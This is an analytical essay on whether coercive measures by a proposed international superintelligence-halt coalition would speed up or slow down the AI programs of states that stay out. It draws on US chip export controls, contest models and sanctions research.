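# Whether coercive pressure to join an AI halt speeds up the AI programs of states that refuse

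## What a halt coalition would do to states that stay out

A halt on superintelligence is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop developing AI above a set level and check one another's compliance. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually every economically relevant kind of thinking. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a ban on building it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the usual objection that each state has an incentive to defect and keep developing AI, even though all might be better off under a mutual moratorium.

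The states inside the agreement (the coalition) could use coercive pressure, meaning penalties they impose or threaten to make an outside state join. They could refuse to sell it chips, sanction its economy, close markets to it and, in the extreme case, use force. Critics think this would backfire because the outside state would see the pressure as an attempt to keep it weak and respond with a crash program, a state-directed project that puts speed above cost. Defenders think the pressure would delay the outside state enough to be worth it.

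It matters who is right, because one capable state that keeps building can undo the restraint of all the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause abroad, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, and the paper says it is unclear how far the most advanced AI of that time was from superintelligence.

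### Compute and its few suppliers

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It is often counted in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and the size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to do 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training and two years to do 10<sup>24</sup>. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so training it on the same sixteen chips would take more than twenty years. Training a frontier model in a reasonable time requires thousands of chips.

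Those chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A handful of governments therefore have jurisdiction over nearly everything a newcomer would have to buy, which makes technology denial (refusing a state the goods, services or know-how it needs) practical in AI. Denial also becomes more effective over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete within a few years.

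It has weak points too. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chips are small and easy to smuggle, while the machines that make them are heavy and hard to install without the seller's help. Controls on equipment are therefore easier to enforce than controls on chips. China already makes some notable AI chips with a domestic supply chain. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, historically by a factor of about three each year. Four years at that rate would bring a 10<sup>24</sup> run down to roughly 10<sup>22</sup>, which the sixteen chips above could finish in a week. Coalition members would ban such research at home, but the ban would not bind an outside state.

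### The draft agreement's terms for non-members

The most detailed public plan is a fifteen-article draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. The treaty's members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and keep every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

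The pressure on non-members starts with chips. Article I gives only members the right to own or operate hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Even non-AI chips need authorization to leave the coalition if they are made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. The 28-nanometre process is mature and makes chips for cars and household electronics, so the clause could affect much more than AI. Non-members could still rent compute in members' data centers, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues note that members could prohibit this as well.

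In an essay on states that stay out, MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-member countries and restrict raw materials for those countries' AI supply chains. If those measures fail, members would turn to economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. Members would also bar their own citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or supervising banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

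The last measure is disruption. Article XII permits "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The acting state must normally try the milder measures first. It must also publish the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for annexation or regime change.

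The coalition would deny chips to states for not being members, but its use of force would depend on what a state does, whether or not it has joined. In principle, a non-member that leaves frontier AI alone would not face force under Article XII, but in practice the draft's limits leave little room. It treats any unauthorized development beyond them as aimed at superintelligence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the training limit with its V3 model, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

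Members get access to supervised chips and the coalition's own clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. They also take on obligations that a proud or suspicious government would find hard to accept. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing and on site, any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

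MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt coalition to a wartime alliance. It argues that some powerful actors will want the prize too much to be deterred, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to succeed. On this view, pressure can work even if the outside state never gives in.

### With China inside or outside

All of this assumes that the United States and China lead together. They are the first two members of the draft's Executive Council, which acts by consensus. They have most frontier developers and enormous influence over trade, and MIRI thinks that if they and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. A state that stayed out might be angry, but it would have few chips, no supplier and no great-power patron.

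A coalition that forms without China would be in a different position, though it might use similar tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which the states that supply chips use their export controls as leverage over others. If China were the target, the coalition would be pressing a state that has its own chip industry, AI companies close behind the American ones, and years of experience with US controls. China could also plausibly reach the dangerous level first once the leaders stopped. The worry about backlash is greatest in this case, and pressure would also have to produce the most delay.

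### US chip controls since 2018

No halt coalition has existed, so nobody has seen one put pressure on an outside state. The closest precedent is US technology controls on China.

- April 2018: the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. It lifted the ban that July.
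- May 2019: the first Trump administration cut off Huawei, a much larger Chinese technology company, from US technology, including semiconductors.
- October 2022: the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-end chips, of computers containing them and of the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as the decisive shift, from rules about particular firms to rules about the compute behind frontier AI.
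- October 2023: a second round caught chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the first.
- December 2024: a third round added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking tools. The government's announcement, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, gives the purpose as restricting China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors for military use.
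- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule set out a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips. The second Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- April to December 2025: the government required licenses for sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then, as Brookings notes, reversed the decision. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the stronger H200.
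- November 2026: a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, filed on the 16th and put into force on the 19th restricts rented compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips bound for any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

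The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. So the United States is already stricter with Chinese companies on rented compute than the MIRI draft, as written, would be with non-members.

The list is a seriously flawed guide to what a halt coalition would provoke, though, because none of these measures came with an offer to join anything. ZTE could pay a fine and change its management, but since 2022 China has had no agreement it could sign, and no inspection it could accept, in exchange for the chips. Meanwhile, the United States kept building its own AI. BIS (2026) says it introduced the November rule to stop Chinese customers from getting round the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, and it describes its mission as including "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A Chinese official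 could understandably call this containment, a policy of keeping a rival weak whatever it agrees to do. A halt coalition, by contrast, would be asking other states to do what its members had already done, and would end the pressure on any state that joined.

This might suggest that a halt would provoke less backlash than the October 2022 rules did. But it could also provoke more, because Washington never threatened to bomb a data center over those rules and never asked China to give up frontier AI altogether.

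### The backlash claim and the delay claim

The backlash claim is that pressure brings the outside state to dangerous capability sooner than no pressure would. The strongest version of the argument concerns the home market. While foreign chips are on sale, a country's AI companies buy them because they are better, and local chipmakers stay small. A cutoff gives local chipmakers all of those customers at once and gives the government a reason to spend as much as it takes to build up the industry. The effort may be wasteful for years, but it leaves the country with a supply chain that no coalition can cut off. CSIS makes this case about China, arguing that controls matter only as long as the United States and its allies have chip technology that China wants, and that a government pushed into a whole-of-nation effort may find methods that leapfrog the current ones. Huang has argued that tighter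 controls would only speed up China's self-reliance and would give up the leverage that comes from keeping China dependent on American compute.

Coercion could also give outside states a motive to race, because a coalition that declares superintelligence decisive enough to justify air strikes shows every outside government how valuable it considers the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold.

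The delay claim is that an outside state reaches dangerous capability later under pressure than it would without it. The best argument for this starts with what the state would have done anyway. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief in favor of controls, says that Xi Jinping's order to achieve technological self-reliance is longstanding party doctrine and predates the US semiconductor rules. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* dates China's drive for its own chips to more than a decade ago. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Asia Times, expects China to buy Nvidia's chips while it can, train competitive models on them, and drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's are good enough. If all this is right, selling chips doesn't make China dependent, and withholding them adds little to its existing determination but takes away the means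 to act on it. However, the order's early date doesn't show how much money and urgency were behind it before the controls, and the backlash claim needs only that pressure added a good deal.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the race will last. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls have backfired but concedes that they "undoubtedly bought time". A defender of delay could accept its whole account of China's new self-reliance and still be right to support the controls, provided dangerous AI arrives before China's home-built chips do. If dangerous AI is fifteen years away, the same facts favor the critics.

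Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the ratio in 2030 is 5 if China's own chip production disappoints and 3 if it succeeds. If Washington enforces its controls strictly, the ratios are 17 and 5. Suppose the critics are right about the mechanism, and strict enforcement turns what would have been a disappointing Chinese chip industry into a successful one. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 under either policy. On these numbers, a backlash that strong would cancel what the controls had gained by 2030 but would not put China ahead of where open trade would have left it, though it might in later years.

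## Why a state can try harder and still fall behind

The Rhodium ratios measure chips, but much of the argument about backlash is about budgets. Effort is what a state puts into a program: money, people and political priority. Capability is what the program can do at a given date, and the backlash claim is about capability. The two usually rise together, but a bigger budget doesn't always mean a faster program, because pressure changes what the money buys as well as how much of it there is. Iraq multiplied its effort after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and still had no bomb ten years later. A simple model shows when effort and capability diverge.

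### A contest between the leader and an outside state

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980 to describe people who spend money competing for the same government favor. Each side buys some amount of whatever wins the contest, and its chance of winning is its share of the total bought. Here the sides are the coalition's leading state (1) and an outside state (2), and they buy AI capability, x.

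Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve a version in which each player has its own stakes and its own costs. Let V be the stakes, meaning how much better off a state is if it wins than if it loses, and let c be the cost of one unit of capability. The outside state chooses x<sub>2</sub> to make this as large as possible:

V<sub>2</sub> · x<sub>2</sub> / (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − c<sub>2</sub> · x<sub>2</sub>

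It keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to its expected prize than the unit costs, which happens when V<sub>2</sub> · x<sub>1</sub> / (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = c<sub>2</sub>. The leader does the same sum with its own numbers. If w stands for V/c, the stakes per unit of cost, then solving the two conditions together gives the outside state's capability:

x<sub>2</sub> = w<sub>1</sub> · w<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

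Its spending is c<sub>2</sub> times that.

The outside state's stakes and costs enter the formula only through w<sub>2</sub>, and capability rises with w<sub>2</sub>. So pressure makes the state more capable only if it raises the stakes by a larger proportion than the cost. If a coalition doubles the cost of a unit of capability, for example, the state becomes more capable only if the pressure also more than doubles the stakes.

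If pressure raises a state's cost per unit but doesn't change its stakes, the state buys fewer units at a higher price, and its total spending can rise or fall depending on whether it is ahead. A 1 percent rise in c<sub>2</sub> changes spending by about (w<sub>2</sub> − w<sub>1</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>) percent. This is negative for a state that is behind, because the prize is now further out of reach and less worth competing for. A state that is ahead would spend more to protect its position. In this model, if a lagging state spends more after the pressure starts, something must have raised its stakes.

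The pressure itself could have raised V<sub>2</sub>. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether the United States and China are racing yet, citing the lack of nuclear-style secrecy and technology controls. If officials in Beijing reason the same way, they will take tighter controls as evidence that a race has begun, and V<sub>2</sub> will go up.

*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), an economics paper on unequal contests, distinguishes a player's strength (how far its effort goes) from its motivation (how much it values the prize). It reports an earlier finding that more strength can make up for less motivation. Pressure reduces an outside state's strength and may increase its motivation, and the disagreement between the backlash and delay claims is largely about which changes more.

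### Spending up, capability down

In this example, a leader has w<sub>1</sub> = 10, and an outside state has stakes of 5 and a unit cost of 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the changes matter.

| | Stakes | Unit cost | Capability | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 5 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Cost doubles | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cost doubles, stakes rise 60% | 8 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
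| Cost doubles, stakes double | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| Cost doubles, stakes triple | 15 | 2 | 1.84 | 3.67 |

With the cost doubled, a 60 percent rise in the stakes leads the outside state to spend 47 percent more than it did before the pressure but end up with 27 percent less capability. The same pattern holds for any rise in the stakes between about 23 and 100 percent. In that range, a coalition that judged the program by its budget would think its policy had backfired, even though the policy had reduced the state's capability.

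Above 100 percent, the backlash claim is right. The model does not rule this out, and a government that comes to see superintelligence as a matter of national survival might well judge the stakes to be several times higher than it did before.

In the contest model, the leader keeps competing, which a coalition under a halt would not do. But even if the leader's capability stays frozen at its no-pressure level of 2.22 and only the outside state adjusts, the doubled cost and 60 percent higher stakes raise the outside state's spending, to 1.52, and lower its capability, to 0.76.

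### How many years a setback costs

Once the coalition has stopped, the most important question is when the outside state will reach dangerous capability. The contest model leaves out time, but a simpler calculation includes it. Suppose the outside state's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and dangerous AI needs G times the compute the state has now. The state will get there in ln G / ln g years. If denial leaves it with only 1/k of the compute it would have had, making up that factor takes another ln k / ln g years.

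Suppose a state needs 1,000 times its present compute, and its compute grows fourfold a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes the same rate, a doubling every six months. Without pressure, the state reaches that level in 5.0 years. If the coalition cuts its compute to a tenth and growth stays at fourfold, it takes 6.6 years. If the cut provokes a crash program that raises growth to fivefold a year, it takes 5.7 years, still longer than without pressure. At sevenfold growth it takes 4.7 years, and the coalition would have done better to leave the state alone. The pressure delays the state if growth stays below about 6.35-fold a year and speeds it up if growth is higher.

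The general formula for break-even growth is g raised to the power 1 + ln k / ln G. So the answer depends heavily on how far the state still has to go:

| Growth in compute still needed | Arrival with no pressure, at 4x a year | Yearly growth that cancels a tenfold setback |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 16x |
| 100-fold | 3.3 years | 8x |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 6.35x |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10.0 years | 5.04x |

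A state close to the dangerous level would need an implausibly large acceleration to make up for the setback, while a state ten years away would need to grow only modestly faster than it would have anyway. This difference underlies the dispute about how long the race will last.

A state that had to build its own supply chain would find it hard to sustain the break-even rate of 6.35-fold growth a year for five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The whole world's chip industry therefore came near the break-even rate for only about a year, even though no one was restricting its supplies.

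Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips, because developers use more of their chips for one model and train for longer. A state running a crash program could also commandeer chips from commercial users. It could do this only once, so the gain is better treated as a smaller shortfall than as faster growth. If pooling chips tripled the compute available to the main project, a tenfold shortfall would shrink to 3.3-fold, and the break-even rate would drop from 6.35-fold to about 5.1-fold.

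The size of k matters just as much, and it varies a lot with export rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the performance gap between chips under US export controls and chips outside them at 23.6-fold, or 3.54-fold under a later loosening. At fourfold annual growth, those gaps equal 2.3 years and 11 months respectively. But these gaps are per chip, and a state can partly make up for weak chips by installing more of them. The gap between the largest sites is also wide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

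A coalition could win the contest in the model's terms and still gain almost no time, because a modest shortfall delays the outside state only briefly. If the 27 percent loss of capability in the contest example is treated as a loss of compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, the delay is less than three months.

### A follower with nobody left to copy

These formulas leave out what the outside state learns from leaders. In practice followers learn a great deal this way, and a halt would take away much of what there is to learn. Gan's model separates a follower's own research from diffusion, meaning ideas that reach the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

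Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and calibrates the model so that the follower would take twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Under those assumptions, diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the follower passes the point where the leader stopped, it has only its own research, which runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability. If dangerous AI lies well past the point where the coalition stopped, the outside state would be slow to reach it.

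Pressure adds little delay before that point. A 25 percent cut in the follower's research speed, which Gan uses to stand for hardware restrictions, moves the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity moves it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion, which stands for better security around algorithms, moves it to 14.9. The follower starts close behind, so there isn't much time to gain. These figures tend to overstate the delay, because Gan assumes the follower makes no extra effort in response. In the simplest version of Gan's model, where research speed is constant, a follower could cancel the halving of diffusion by raising its research about 60 percent.

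Pressure can also backfire if denial pushes a state to replace copying with its own research, because the state would then catch up sooner once the leader halts. Gan compares followers that have the same six-month lag and the same speed when the leader halts, but differ in how much of their progress comes from diffusion. A follower that gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion takes 12 months to catch up, one that gets 41 percent takes 7.6 months, and one that relies entirely on its own research takes 6. Before the halt, nobody could tell these followers apart by looking at their models. A state's capability may therefore look unchanged for years while it makes this switch, and the coalition may learn only after it halts that it has half the time it expected.

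The starting lag and the twelve months come from scenario judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of any country. The order of the cases is more reliable than the number of months.

### What the models leave out

The contest model holds the leader's stakes fixed. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) shows that when the underdog comes to value the prize more, both players try harder, while a favorite who values it more discourages the underdog. If a frightened coalition responded to a crash program with tighter enforcement, the outside state's costs would rise again. The coalition might instead abandon the halt and start building, in which case the crash program would have done serious damage even though it was getting nowhere.

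Neither calculation includes learning by doing. In the contest, c<sub>2</sub> is constant, but chipmakers' costs fall and their work improves as they produce more and find out what goes wrong. If the home-market argument for backlash is right, the outside state would be less capable in the second year of pressure and perhaps more capable in the eighth. A model with a one-off setback and a constant growth rate can't represent that properly.

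The contest model also leaves out thresholds. In the model, a little capability wins a state a little of the prize, whereas superintelligence might be worth nothing until someone has it. A state with no hope of reaching the threshold has a reason to quit, and a state just short of it has a reason to commit all its resources. Adding a third player captures some of this, because nobody ever drops out of the two-player contest. Díaz-García and colleagues show that the weakest of three players drops out when its cost per unit of capability, as a fraction of its stakes, is at least the sum of the other two players' fractions. With the numbers used above, those fractions are 0.1 for the leader and 0.2 for the main outside state, so a smaller state would give up once a unit of capability cost it 30 percent of the prize. Pressure might therefore end a minor state's program but only slow a major one's.

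The largest omission is probably algorithms. The growth rate g combines gains from better algorithms with gains from more chips, and recent estimates of algorithmic progress are well above the historical rate of threefold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If the chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, the combined rate is 25-fold, and a tenfold shortage of chips puts the outside state about nine months behind, compared with 20 months at fourfold growth.

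But the two kinds of progress may not be separate. Epoch AI argues in its post that much of the measured gain could come from a few inventions that help more at larger scale. In one comparison it cites, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A state with fewer chips would then gain less from the same idea. It might also have fewer ideas, since the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If so, a shortage of chips lowers g as well as setting the state back by k, and the nine-month figure is too low.

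### Why "they spent more after the controls" is weak evidence

Both the backlash claim and the delay claim depend on what would have happened without pressure, which nobody can observe. People usually compare spending before and after the controls and attribute the difference to the controls, but this works only if nothing else changed.

Much else changed in the Chinese case, and some of it began before the October 2022 rules. FDD notes that Beijing has put billions of dollars into chips through a national investment fund since 2014. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules, and demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide. China would surely have spent more on them in 2023 even if Washington had done nothing.

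The Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the controls, reports that Chinese firms supplied less than 15 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. A shrinking market can't explain this large rise, because China's equipment imports also reached a record. But the figures don't show how much the share would have risen without the controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive, but that claim depends on the same missing comparison. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* is more careful, using China's rise in solar power and electric cars to warn against relying on anecdotes to judge what would have happened without the controls.

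Defenders of the controls have the same problem, because China's continued lag in chips doesn't show that the controls sustain it.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on exports with military uses in China. A draft of the rule covered 77 categories of product, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The paper compares Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, while their R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. This comparison is much better evidence that controls can increase effort than a before-and-after chart would be. The increase in patent applications is also some evidence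 of results, though a firm with a patent may still be unable to make a working chip.

Studies of the Entity List, the US list of foreign firms that American companies need a license to supply, are harder to interpret because the government does not choose firms at random. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. It also reviews several papers in which listed firms did more R&D. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matches listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and finds no increase in R&D.

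Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Researchers often use R&D intensity, which is R&D divided by revenue. If listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58 percent and its R&D budget stays the same, its R&D intensity rises to 2.4 times its previous level, although the firm isn't trying any harder.

Even the best of these studies would miss a crash program. They compare some Chinese firms with others, so a national effort that raised R&D equally in both groups wouldn't show up. To detect it, researchers would need a country much like China that faced no controls, and no such country exists.

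## Whether foreign pressure rallies a country behind its government

A crash program begins with a political decision, and critics of coercion often expect foreign pressure to make that decision easier. They predict a rally effect, in which people see the pressure as an attack on the nation and increase their support for the government or its policy, or at least for self-reliance. Anyone who still wanted to negotiate would look disloyal and lose influence, and the program would get funded. In the contest model, this is one way pressure could raise the stakes.

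### Rhodesia and Serbia

In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung argued that the hardship sanctions cause can pull a society together behind its government, whereas supporters of sanctions usually assume it will turn citizens against their rulers. He illustrated this general theory with Rhodesia, whose white-minority government under Ian Smith faced international sanctions after declaring independence from Britain in November 1965. Whether people rally behind their government depends largely on whom they blame. They have to believe that the foreigners are punishing all of them and not just their leaders, and to mind giving in more than they mind the hardship.

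Rhodesia did hold out at first. Hawkins (1967), in *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions*, reported that the economy was beginning to grow again after twelve months of voluntary sanctions and eight months of mandatory ones. A guerrilla war and international pressure brought the Rhodesian authorities to a settlement only in 1979. But a government can survive sanctions without the public rallying behind it, and Smith had little need of a rally if the sanctions did little damage. Galtung was also writing while the sanctions were still in force, and he acknowledged that crucial primary sources were not yet available.

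In Rhodesia, Ian Smith needed the loyalty only of the white minority, since the Black majority had very little say in who governed. Similarly, a government might need to unite only the few people who could stop its AI program.

Galtung later made a similar argument about Serbia. In notes from 1993, included in *Economic sanctions* (2006), he wrote that the UN Security Council had unified the population where President Slobodan Milošević might have failed, and had thereby prolonged the war. The democratic opposition still disagreed with the government, especially over violence, but both considered the sanctions unjust. Galtung based this on conversations in the region, not a survey. He also describes something weaker than a rally, because people can resent sanctions without coming to support the government.

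### Experiments in Russia

Vladimir Putin's approval ratings stayed very high after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2014, even though the Russian economy was doing badly. Many observers concluded that the sanctions had helped him. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) tested this with a survey experiment. In November 2016, interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Russians how strongly they supported the country's leadership, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some respondents first heard a reminder that the United States had sanctioned Russia since 2014, others heard the same about the European Union, and the rest heard neither.

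If sanctions cause a rally, the reminders should have raised support. Average support was 3.52 without a reminder, 3.40 with a reminder of American sanctions and 3.46 with a reminder of European sanctions. In a second survey, of 1,600 people in January 2017, average support was 3.59 without a reminder and 3.71 with the American one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Support rose to 3.95 when interviewers said the sanctions were a response to the annexation of Crimea. Frye concludes that Russians were rallying around the annexation, which was extremely popular, and not in response to the sanctions. Someone who only compared Putin's ratings before and after 2014 would have attributed the increase to the sanctions.

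If the same holds for AI, the effect of foreign pressure depends heavily on what citizens think of the program that the coalition wants to stop. Sanctions that name a popular national project as their target may remind people of something they like about their government. If people are afraid of superintelligence, the reminder could instead reduce their support for the government.

Frye's design can miss some rallies. By late 2016 Russians had lived with the sanctions for more than two years, so they learned nothing new from the reminder, and the design would not detect a rally that began and faded in 2014. The sanctions were also narrow, targeting firms and individuals involved in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. They did little harm to the general public, which Frye suggests may be why the Kremlin could not use them more effectively to rally support. If a coalition moved from chip restrictions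 to general economic sanctions, as MIRI proposes, the targeted government would have more to use in rallying support.

The sanctions did damage opinion of the United States, which imposed them. In the first survey, average support for the United States was 1.92 among respondents reminded of the sanctions and 2.10 among those who were not. That support may recover quickly. In January 2017, respondents who were told that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions rated the United States about 0.3 points higher than those who were told nothing.

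### Chinese attitudes to trade and technology

Chinese officials describe US technology controls as an attack on the country. In May 2025, after the US Commerce Department warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, Foreign Minister Wang Yi accused Washington of bullying and of seeking "a complete blockade" of China's chips, as Bishop (2025) reported in the newsletter *Sinocism*. The US sanctions on Huawei from 2018 to 2020 also set off strong nationalist feeling online among the Chinese public, according to *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei*, a study of posts on a popular discussion site.

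The best evidence that foreign pressure changes what people want comes from three online experiments in China, each with about 3,000 people, reported in *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022). Some respondents first read that the United States had raised its trade barriers. All respondents then said whether China should raise or lower its own, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more open trade.

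| Survey | Fall in support for open trade after the reminder | Wanted higher barriers, without reminder | Wanted higher barriers, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | about 0.7 points | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 0.7 points | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 0.9 points | 52% | 70% |

Steinberg and Tan added a parallel experiment on technology to each of the first two surveys. Respondents who read about US restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favor technology cooperation with foreign firms. Only a small part of the effect on trade came from a wish to retaliate against the United States, while most of it came from a turn against open trade in general. An outside state whose public reacted this way might become warier of suppliers unconnected to the coalition.

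The samples were younger and better educated than the Chinese population, but age, income and education made almost no difference to the results. The bigger limitation is that respondents didn't have to give anything up when they answered. Someone who wants less cooperation with foreign firms has not agreed to pay higher taxes for a chip industry. The experiments also don't show how much a one-point shift on the survey scale would change the stakes a government perceives.

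Support for self-reliance can also rise when support for the government does not. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021) compares Chinese surveys from before and after the start of the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands and the trade war of 2018–19. In both cases, anti-foreign feeling rose moderately, while solidarity among Chinese people stayed largely stable and general political support did not change.

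A rally would be hard to detect in surveys of Chinese citizens. According to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025), they report extremely high support for the regime, and probably exaggerate it because the subject is sensitive. If almost everyone already claims to support the government, reported support has little room to rise.

### How long the feeling lasts

The preference for closing the economy seems to last for years. Between April and July 2019, the United States raised tariffs sharply and cut off Huawei, and support for open trade among respondents who had read no reminder fell by about two points. In 2021, under a new American president and with no fresh escalation, support was still about as low. Steinberg and Tan surveyed different people each time, so some of the fall could have come from differences between the samples.

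Willingness to bear the costs may fade sooner. Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves, in August 2018 and January 2019, and gave them different hypothetical outcomes of the trade war. Respondents valued China's reputation for resolve, so they approved of a government that stood firm, but they approved of it less when they expected economic losses. The losses mattered less than a fifth as much as reputation in August, and about half as much by January, after the trade war had fully escalated. Among people with a more favorable view of the United States, the two mattered almost equally.

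*Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions*, by Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Russia, where people who felt economic strain were more likely to favor peace negotiations. This is only a correlation, and those people may have differed from other Russians in other ways.

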